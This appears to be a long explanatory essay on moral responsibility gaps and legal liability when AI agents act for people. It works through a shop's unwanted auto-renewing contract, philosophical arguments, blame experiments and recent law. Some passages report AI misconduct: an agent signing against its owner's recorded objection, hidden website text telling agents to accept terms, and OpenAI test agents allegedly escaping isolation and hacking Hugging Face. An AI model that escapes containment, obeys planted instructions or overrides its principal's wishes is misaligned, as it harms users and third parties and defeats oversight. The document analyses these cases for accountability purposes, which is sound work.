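| **Helped cause the renewal?** | Yes, by writing the instruction and connecting the card | Yes, by building software that accepts such terms without asking | Yes, by choosing the contract and signing it |
| **Had a duty?** | To look after the shop's commitments | To build a reasonably careful buyer and warn users about known weaknesses | Only in the sense of having the job of buying boxes |
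| **Deserves blame?** | Perhaps a little | Depends on what its tests had shown | No, on most views |
| **Owes an explanation?** | To any business partner | To the owner | It can produce one but doesn't owe one |

Someone can have one kind of responsibility without the others. A person who bought the shop a week after the signing would not have caused it and would not deserve blame for it, but would still have a duty to deal with the contract.

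Whether someone must pay for a harm is a separate question from whether they are to blame for it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, uses *moral liability* for a moral duty to compensate someone, and doubts that a person must be blameworthy to have it. The renewal may be a case of liability without blame, if the owner owes the supplier for a second year but is not at fault.

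### The responsibility gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that machines that learn would upset the usual way of assigning blame. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. The operating instructions, written or just understood, mark where the manufacturer's control ends and the user's begins. A machine that changes its own behavior during use has no such instructions. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

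Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives a much more serious example, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejects all three.

Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
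2. For some harmful acts of a learning system, nobody had enough control and foresight.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for those acts.
5. But somebody should.

Matthias and Sparrow respond to this *responsibility gap* differently. Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines and has to change its moral practices and laws. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

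### How much control and foresight blame requires

People often deserve blame for things they neither controlled directly nor predicted exactly. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher describes two models for this kind of responsibility. One is people's responsibility for animals they train. The other, from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, is the responsibility of people who supervise and direct others.

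Königs describes an engineer who sends out a new autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not control or predict what the vehicle would do, but is clearly to blame. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where the harm is not due to anyone's carelessness or malice. This seems right, and it greatly reduces the number of cases the argument covers.

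It is harder to say how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. The shop owner couldn't have predicted that the agent would pick this supplier, but could have predicted that it might agree to something the owner would refuse. If such a vague prediction is enough, everyone who delegates anything foresees every failure. But requiring an exact prediction would mean that people could rarely be blamed for accidents of any kind.

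A middle position is to judge the owner by the precautions available beforehand. Adding "no automatic renewal" takes ten seconds, or about 8 cents of the owner's time at $30 an hour, while a 5% chance of an unwanted $1,400 renewal is an expected loss of $70. Even so, leaving it out looks careless only to someone who already knows which instruction was missing, and writing one for each of a thousand possible terms would take nearly three hours. It is fairer to ask whether the owner neglected an easy precaution that covers many cases, such as "ask me before agreeing to anything that lasts longer than a year." By that standard the owner was probably a little careless, though less so if this was their first time using an agent.

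Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, objects to the argument more broadly. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new technologies. The ways people assign responsibility do adapt, but they can become unfair. A society could close every responsibility gap by deciding that users deserve blame for whatever their agents do, which is the kind of injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

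### Whether anyone had enough control

Sparrow gives two reasons why the programmers of an autonomous weapon may not be to blame. They may have warned buyers that it sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. And a system that learns may make choices its programmers neither encouraged nor predicted, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This comparison understates the responsibility of companies that sell AI agents, because unlike the parents, they can still update the agent, change when it asks for approval, or switch it off.

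An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks this reasoning doesn't extend to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer doesn't control the choice. He thinks such a weapon would be more like a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. But most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle, not only for recruiting them but also for any civilians they kill, because the commander put them in a position where that was likely.

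Matthias's version depends heavily on machines that learn while they work. The language model in an agent usually stays the same between updates, although the agent's notes and the messages it reads affect what it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that responsibility gaps don't require learning. A self-driving car may combine one company's vehicle with another's software and data from many drivers, under rules set by several agencies. Each party may contribute to a crash that none could have predicted or prevented alone. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, and it also arises in bureaucracies with no AI.

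Königs asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to name human conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. Carelessness and malice don't qualify because they are blameworthy in both cases, and careful conduct doesn't seem to qualify either, since it is usually blameless in both.

A comparison with a human delegate gives a better answer. Suppose a careful owner hires an assistant with excellent references. The assistant reads the renewal clause, knows the owner would refuse it, and signs anyway to save an afternoon's work. The assistant deserves the blame, and the owner deserves none. Now suppose an equally careful owner uses a well-tested agent, which records the owner's objection in its notes and signs anyway. The owner still deserves no blame, but now there is no assistant to blame. Königs discusses a similar definition of the responsibility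 gap by Johannes Himmelreich. He objects that it doesn't specify which person to imagine in the machine's place, since some people who did the same thing would have an excuse. This is a problem for a general definition, but the details of a particular case often make it clear enough which person to imagine.

The packaging contract isn't a convincing example of a gap in this sense. Nobody had mentioned renewal, so a new human assistant who signed it would also deserve little blame.

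In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

Thinking about levels of risk also weakens the claim that companies lack foresight. Suppose that once in every 10,000 purchases, an agent signs a contract its user would have refused, and ten million users each make one purchase a month. The company can't tell which users will suffer, but it can expect about 1,000 bad contracts a month. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But the company can decide without that guarantee whether 1,000 bad contracts is too many, and it can deserve blame for that decision.

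It's less clear how many harms that nobody is to blame for would be too many. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse when nobody is to blame, and society accepts this if the risk is as low as technology allows and is spread fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this nearly assumes the answer, because the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care for systems whose behavior emerges from many parties' contributions.

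### Whether the agent can deserve blame

Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would have moral claims of its own. An army that sent such machines to war in place of humans would still be risking soldiers' lives, because the machines would count as soldiers too.

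The requirement that it suffer is debatable, because people blame companies, which don't suffer apart from their members. Danaher reports Christian List's suggestion that some AI systems may be enough like group agents such as companies to have a form of moral and legal responsibility. But a company has directors who can explain a decision, apologize for it and change the policy behind it. The shop's agent could have a deposit set aside to pay for its mistakes, but a deposit, like an insurance policy, wouldn't make the agent deserve blame.

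*Asymmetric Communication* holds that accountability, like commitment, is a standing that people give one another, so it stays with people no matter how capable AI becomes. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI that standing. For now, people can't transfer responsibility to an agent that carries out a task for them.

This claim is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a gap in responsibility. Even if responsibility can't move to the agent, there may still be no person who deserves blame for what the agent did. The claim also doesn't help decide whether the owner or the company is responsible.

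### Whether somebody has to be to blame

Sparrow argues that respect for enemies requires someone to be responsible for killing them, and that an army otherwise treats them like vermin. Königs replies that there are other ways to show respect, and that saving even one life would matter more than showing it in this way. Whoever is right about war, the argument has little force when the harm is only financial, such as a bill for boxes.

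Another worry is that people will take less care if they can escape blame. Königs answers that careless people don't escape it, since a responsibility gap arises only when everyone was careful. This is a good reply in principle, but people also need a way to find out who was careless, and that may be impossible in a long chain of companies.

According to Danaher's summary, Tigard thinks it is unreasonable to insist on blaming someone if no person or machine is a fitting target for blame. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies to Königs that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Their dispute seems to be mostly about the word "gap", since Königs had already said that if the word implies a problem, his claim is simply that there are no gaps.

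Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients will fail the other. People can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or hand it to another person, who then carries the burden. Danaher thinks that handing it to a machine is sometimes better than any of these, but only if we accept that nobody will be responsible in the usual way. He adds that some systems make tragic choices harder.

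Danaher's argument is more convincing about blame than about accountability. Suppose the shop has to cut the hours of one of two employees who both badly need the money. Letting software choose might spare the owner some guilt, and there may be no fair reason to blame anyone for the result. But the employee who loses the hours can still ask for an explanation, and "the software decided" isn't a good one.

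Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar distinction. They think people have paid too much attention to blame, and they describe four responsibility gaps. The examples here are new.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A careful owner and a careful company end up with a bad contract |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The owner can't tell a local supplier why the agent dropped it |
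| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A town can't explain a refused grant because a contractor keeps the software's workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfill it | A manager at the agent's maker looks only at how many purchases it completes |

A harm that nobody is to blame for may be tolerable if people can explain it and are working to prevent the next one. It is harder to accept that nobody can explain a harm, or that nobody is working to prevent another, and either can be true even when somebody is clearly to blame.

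Kiener (2022) asks whether people can close a responsibility gap at will by taking responsibility. The owner could say, "I chose to use this agent, so I'll explain what happened and put it right." That would give the owner a duty to do both, but it couldn't make them deserve blame for something that wasn't their fault, any more than a false confession could.

### The owner, the company or both

A delegate's duties can depend on how the job is assigned. An assistant told to order boxes for a shop has done the job once the order is placed, even if the boxes never arrive, but an assistant told to make sure the shop has boxes has not done the job until it has them. Open delegation, like the second instruction, therefore makes a human delegate responsible for more. An AI agent can be given the larger job but can't be blamed for doing it badly, so the blame has to fall on people or on nobody.

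There are good reasons to hold the owner responsible, who chose to delegate, benefits from it, knows what the shop needs and can limit what the agent spends. But the owner can't inspect the model or change how it was trained. The company can, but it knows nothing about the lease. It makes sense to hold each responsible for what it could control. The owner answers for not telling the agent about the shop's particular needs, and the company answers for an agent that signs long commitments without asking.

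Shares of responsibility needn't add up to 100%. If two employees each forget to lock the same door, neither is less careless because the other also forgot. Involving more people can therefore leave more people to blame, provided each could have done something about the outcome.

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to specify what people need to remain responsible for an autonomous system. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. *Tracking* requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. *Tracing* requires at least one of these people to understand what the system can do and to recognize their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest addressing all four gaps by designing whole organizations, not just machines, around this kind of control.

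Neither condition requires a person to approve every step. An agent that stops at a renewal clause because the lease ends in the spring is tracking the owner's reasons, even if nobody is watching. But an owner who approves every request without reading it may have no meaningful control.

The packaging agent tracked the owner's wish for a low price but not their dislike of renewals. Tracing also partly failed, because nobody knew both which terms the shop couldn't accept and that the agent tends to accept standard terms. The owner knew the first, and the company presumably knew the second. The company could have fixed this by telling users about the tendency or by making the agent ask about renewals.

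Tracking does not settle whose reasons should count when they conflict. For example, an agent whose maker earns a fee from sellers might track the maker's reasons very well. Meaningful human control is also more useful for designing a system than for assigning blame afterward, because when it is missing, one still has to ask who should have provided it.

### Do vague instructions excuse the person who gave them?

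All open delegation leaves something unsaid, so whether a principal is at fault for a vague instruction depends on how they could expect this delegate to fill the gap. Telling a bookkeeper of ten years to "sort out the packaging" is reasonable, because the bookkeeper knows about the lease. Giving the same instruction to an agent that knows nothing about the shop is riskier, and giving it unchanged to an agent that signed a bad contract last month is careless.

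The owner could truthfully say in their defense that they never asked for a renewal, so they didn't intend the harm. But they could still be accused of carelessness for what they failed to ask for. Their defense is stronger if the company advertised the agent as one that understands what its users want, because the owner then had some reason to think a short instruction would be enough.

Some people give vague instructions on purpose. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many participants set a machine's goal to profit and let it work out how to cheat. A shop owner might tell an agent to "do whatever it takes" to get good reviews, hoping that it will write fake ones. This owner deserves at least as much blame as one who openly asks for fake reviews, because both want the same result and the vague one has also prepared an excuse.

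### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

Suppose the owner has a part-time clerk approve the agent's contracts. The clerk mostly packs parcels, has never read a supply contract and gets two minutes for each one. When a contract renews unexpectedly, the owner points out that the clerk approved it. That approval is almost no evidence that the clerk was careless. In the programming study *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed only 17% of hidden defects. If the clerk does about as well with contracts, five out of six bad ones will get through, however conscientious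 the clerk is.

The clerk is in a moral crumple zone. They could not judge the work, did not choose the arrangement and perhaps could not refuse it. The person who put them in that position deserves more of the blame. Sparrow has a similar worry about officers who have to answer for weapons whose choices they didn't control, and about fighter pilots who rely on an AI to identify hostile aircraft.

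An owner who personally approves contracts they know they can't understand deserves some blame, because they could have asked an accountant, kept the agent to small orders or refused to sign. They aren't to blame for missing a clause that only a trained reader would notice. If the company's product showed the owner a one-line summary and an "approve" button, the company also helped cause the failure, and the owner's approval doesn't completely excuse it.

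Requiring a competent approver would avoid the problem but often defeats the purpose of delegating. Matthias makes this point about a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. If a specialist were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system. An easier protection is to let approvers answer "I can't judge this" and have the software treat that answer as a refusal.

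### Records of provenance and ownership

Two proposals from 2026 would make responsibility easier to trace by recording what agents do and who stands behind them.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, are concerned with harms that arise when components that each passed a safety review fail in combination. They want systems to record *provenance*, meaning which components and parties contributed to an outcome and what each party knew. They define the causal contribution κ of a party p to a harm ω as

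κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ],

where τ is the sequence of events that occurred and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence without p's relevant decisions. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The standard is what a reasonably informed person in that role should have anticipated, so a party can't escape by avoiding information. Whatever individual parties don't bear falls to institutions, such as regulators that could have closed the gap, and the total has to be 1.

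Suppose the unwanted contract had a 90% chance of renewing, rather than 100%, because the owner might have remembered to cancel it. A clearer instruction would have reduced this to 10%, and an agent that asks about renewals would have reduced it to 30%. The owner's κ is then 0.8 and the company's is 0.6. If both could have foreseen the harm and institutions bear none of the responsibility, the owner's share is 57% and the company's is 43%. If institutions bear 30%, the shares fall to 40% and 30%. The definitions set the ratio between the owner's and the company's shares, but not the institutions' share.

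Foreseeability affects the result much more than the measured probabilities do. If the owner could not reasonably have foreseen the renewal, their share falls from 57% to zero. Hu and colleagues accept that people have to judge whether a harm was foreseeable. They also say that users can foresee a harm only if someone told them about the risk beforehand, and that users should not be expected to have unusual technical knowledge. This protects users from blame for obscure software faults, but it seems too lenient here, because a shop owner can know, without any warning from an AI company, that supply contracts sometimes renew.

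The formula also fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose a document reader drops the last page of a contract, which contains the renewal clause, but the model would have ignored that clause anyway. Correcting either fault alone would change nothing, so κ is zero for both companies and the formula assigns all the responsibility to institutions. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 is also questionable, for the same reason that the employees who forgot to lock the door can't split their carelessness between them.

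In experiments on four sets of agent tasks, Hu and colleagues' monitors predicted from the early steps whether an agent would fail, much more accurately than chance or a language model asked to judge directly. In a web-browsing example, the researchers attributed one warning sign, a badly aimed search, to the developer of the agent's skill. They attributed another, a detour to an outside search engine, to the platform's operator. The monitor showed only that runs with these steps often fail. The researchers decided who was at fault, and the experiments didn't test whether they were right.

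Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, address the more basic problem that anyone can copy an agent and deny owning it. They propose a digital identity that records an agent's model, its typical behavior, a cryptographic key and the person it acts for. An ownership credential names the responsible human. A separate delegation credential specifies what the agent may do and for how long, such as making trades of up to $50,000 for one year. Comparing an agent's behavior with its record can also reveal that someone has secretly replaced the model. Ramil and colleagues treat an owner who disclaims responsibility as a security threat, like a forged identity.

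This would stop an owner from denying that an agent was theirs. But it records the owner as responsible without giving a reason why the owner should be. For many products, it's also unclear whom to list, since the user gives the agent its tasks while the company runs it and can shut it off.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership and delegation credentials | Who authorized the agent, within what limits and for how long | Whether a mandate that never mentions renewal allows it |
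| A log of the agent's steps | Whether the agent read the renewal clause | Whether the company should have made it ask |
| A rerun with a different instruction | Whether the instruction made a difference | Whether the owner should have thought of it |

These records can disprove the claim that nobody had enough control and foresight to be blamed, which is especially useful when many companies are involved and each blames another. They don't settle how much control blame requires, whether software can deserve blame, or whether somebody has to be to blame at all.

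*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others, *epistemic responsibility gaps* and *control misalignments*. The names suggest a useful distinction between cases where someone is responsible but nobody can tell who, and cases where nobody had adequate control. A record may be enough to resolve the first kind, but in the second even a perfect record would only confirm the lack of control. Monitors that can stop an agent before it does something irreversible are more promising there, because they give somebody control.

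Records can also create new moral crumple zones. If the agent writes "contract renews automatically" on line 4,000 of a log, the company can say that the owner had the information, which makes the owner easier to blame even though the entry made them no more likely to notice the clause.

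## Blame and legal liability

A shop owner may care less about whether they deserve blame for the renewed contract than about whether others will blame them and whether they have to pay. Researchers have tested how people assign blame when a machine is involved, while who has to pay depends on the law.

### Does delegating to a machine reduce blame?

People tend to behave more selfishly when they share a decision, perhaps because they feel less responsible for it. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) tested whether sharing with a computer feels different from sharing with a person. Players could take 6 units and leave a recipient 1, or choose 5 for everyone. Some decided alone, while others had a human or computer partner, and the selfish option went through only if both partners chose it. The computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier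 sessions. The experiment had 399 participants, with about 60 deciders in each version.

Players rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those with a human partner felt about 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. A computer partner had much the same effect. Responsibility ratings differed by 2.35 points between players with human and computer partners, which could easily be chance, and guilt ratings differed by less than a point. These ratings measure how people felt about their own part in a shared decision, not how others would judge someone who handed a decision over.

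*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) came closer to that. Its 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was a person for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The algorithm performed as well as the people in the room. For each possible choice and outcome, participants also decided how much to add to or take from the pay of the person who made this choice for them, up to 40 units (€4).

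After a failure, participants awarded an average of 12.96 units to someone who had delegated to the machine and 8.53 to someone who had done the work themselves (p = 0.041). When the delegate was a person, the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, which do not clearly differ. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto machines but not onto other people.

That conclusion requires the first difference, 4.43 units, to be reliably larger than the second, 0.97. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The average payments were also rewards, even after failures, so people who delegated to the machine received a slightly larger reward rather than avoiding a fine. Participants don't seem to have expected this advantage, since they delegated to the machine only slightly more often than to a person (56% against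 46%, not a significant difference).

By contrast, Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded delegating to a person more than delegating to a computer, whatever the outcome. The decision was part of a game about trust, and people may object more to using a machine for that than for a puzzle.

More recent studies suggest that the machine's role matters. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined advice in a study of 633 participants. When someone followed selfish advice, participants assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI advisor than to a human one (35.74 versus 37.79), and more to the person who took the advice. But they didn't punish that person differently depending on whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

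*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked people to judge both a human and an AI. In one condition, participants gave the human an average blame score of about 94 and the AI about 25. In another experiment, either the human or the AI gave instructions and the other carried out a hack. When the instructor had "medium agency", participants put more blame on whichever carried out the hack, even if it was the AI.

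Delegating may therefore shift some blame away from the owner, particularly if the agent itself did the objectionable part. Owners would be unwise to count on this, because the evidence that delegating protects them is limited, and in the advice experiment people's views about responsibility didn't carry over to how much they punished.

### Agency law

When one person acts for another, courts start from agency law. It covers employees, brokers and anyone else who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under their control. Suppose the owner told a human assistant never to accept automatic renewal, and the assistant signed the contract anyway. The assistant had no *actual authority* to sign it. But if the owner had the assistant deal with suppliers from the shop's email address, the supplier could reasonably believe the assistant was allowed to sign. This is *apparent authority*, and it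 would usually bind the shop. The owner could then claim the loss from the assistant.

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent must be a person, meaning a human or an organization that can have rights and duties, and both the agent and the party it acts for must consent to the relationship. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, when software accepts an offer, its user has accepted it, much as if they had sent a signed letter.

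The supplier ends up in about the same position as with a human assistant, but the owner is worse off because the software has no money and nobody can sue it. To recover the loss, the owner needs a claim against the company that made the agent.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

Lawmakers dealt with contracts between machines long before language models. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

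In the packaging case, the owner could contest only the attribution, by arguing that the renewal fell outside the agent's mandate and so wasn't the owner's act. This would probably fail, because the owner assigned the agent to this purchase and the supplier couldn't see the mandate. Contracts also generally bind people who accept the terms without reading them. Laws that restrict automatic renewal might have helped, but they mostly protect consumers.

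So the contract probably binds the shop. The company that made the agent isn't a party to it. Changing the facts could change the result:

| Change to the story | Does the contract probably bind the shop? |
| --- | --- |
| The owner privately told the agent to refuse renewals | Yes, because the supplier couldn't have known |
| The agent had told the supplier that the shop refuses renewals, then signed a form that included one | Less clear, because the supplier had reason to think the acceptance was a mistake |
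| The supplier's website contained hidden text telling agents to accept | Probably not, if the owner can prove the trick |
| A stranger took over the owner's account and signed | Probably not, though careless security could complicate the case |

If the contract is binding but the owner cancels before the second year's boxes ship, the supplier can usually claim only its loss from the cancellation, not the full price. If the boxes sell for $1,400 and would have cost the supplier $1,100 to make and deliver, that loss is about $300.

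### Negligence

The owner might try to show that the company was careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss.

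The owner could argue that a careful company would have made its agent ask before accepting a long commitment. The company could reply that the owner should have mentioned renewals, and this argument might reduce any award. A bigger obstacle is that the owner lost only money, and courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence without injury or property damage unless the two sides had a special relationship. The owner also accepted terms of service that probably make users responsible for what their agents do. The claim would therefore probably fail.

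Negligence law covers some purely financial losses, including those from careless statements to customers. The best-known example involving AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterward, which the airline didn't allow. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

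The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

This was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information without carrying out a transaction. Still, if the supplier's chatbot had told the owner that the contract didn't renew, the supplier would probably be liable. The case would be harder if only the shop's agent had read the chatbot's message. A misrepresentation claim requires that someone relied on the statement, and a court would have to decide whether an owner can rely on something that only their software read.

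### California's ban on the autonomy defense

California has since ruled out Air Canada's kind of argument by statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, usually known by its bill number, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so the law was mainly a precaution. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared the bill would also exclude evidence of causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The enacted law expressly allows evidence of all three.

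A company therefore can't argue "the agent did it, so we aren't liable", but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. These defenses are hard to separate because an agent's autonomy is often what makes its behavior hard to foresee. Courts will have to decide when evidence of unpredictability amounts to the forbidden defense. The law closes one legal version of the responsibility gap, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case, which for the shop owner includes showing that the company was careless.

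### Product liability

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 rules and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

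The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

Proving a defect in an AI model could be very difficult, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. A claimant with a plausible case can get relevant evidence from the manufacturer. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

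A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software or a missing safety update under its control. Terms of service can't exclude liability to the injured person.

None of this would help the shop. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and for financial losses that follow from these. It doesn't cover an unwanted bill. It also excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. A family might have a claim if a defective agent deleted its photographs, but a shop that lost its order records this way would not.

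American courts have not settled how far product liability extends to AI. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and its claims included strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A ruling for Florida might help people injured by a chatbot, but American product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses.

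### An employer's liability

Employers have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. For example, a shop's human assistant, angry about a late delivery, might falsely tell other shops that the supplier's boxes are unsafe. The supplier could then claim from the shop without showing that the owner had chosen or supervised the assistant badly.

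An AI agent isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't cover it. If the agent sent the same message, the supplier would have to show that the owner or the company was careless, or persuade a court to treat the message as the owner's own statement. A business that replaces an employee with software may therefore become harder to sue over some wrongs.

The rule makes little difference to the packaging contract, which would bind the shop anyway. A clerk who approved the contract for the shop may be in a moral crumple zone, but the business, not the clerk, would normally be liable to the supplier.

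### Agents in users' accounts

A user can let an agent into their account on a website even if the site's owner objects. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser's assistant, which shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their direction. Amazon had told Perplexity that it wouldn't authorize this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). The suit alleged violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart.

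In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court treated Amazon's refusal as decisive, whether or not the customers had given permission. The injunction never took effect, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated it on 4 August. The appeals court reasoned that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) "contemplates access by a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026), and held that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers in the sense the law requires.

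The ruling fits the older view of software as an instrument of its user. It helps companies that make shopping agents, but it is a preliminary ruling on whether Amazon was likely to win, and the court sent the case back for further proceedings (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The reasoning concerns an anti-hacking law and doesn't settle whether using an agent breaks a website's terms, or who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

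### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. OpenAI built the agents, gave them the task and ran the evaluation, and no customer's vague instruction contributed to the break-in. This makes it fairly easy to consider what a company ought to foresee without also weighing a customer's share of the blame.

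OpenAI has acknowledged some of the facts. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company said in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised systems at Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face said the intrusion reached five customer datasets.

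California's case goes much further, and no court has ruled on it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, deliberately left out protections, tested the models in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

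Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but OpenAI can hardly call a problem unforeseeable if every major lab has identified it.

A better defense would be that OpenAI took reasonable precautions and the agents defeated them in a way nobody could have predicted. The strength of this defense depends on how specifically a company has to foresee a harm. OpenAI may have had no reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it was testing whether the agents could hack, so it was fairly obvious that they might escape and hack something.

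It also matters when OpenAI learned of the 80 incidents. Those it knew about before the attack would be strong evidence that it should have expected another. Those it discovered later show that the problem was widespread, but not what OpenAI could have foreseen in July.

The court could decide the case without settling any of this. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It is also suing for public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. The court might be able to find that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards without ruling on foreseeability.

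The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or affected user as a violation. If they stayed near $400,000, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

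### Proposals for changing who pays

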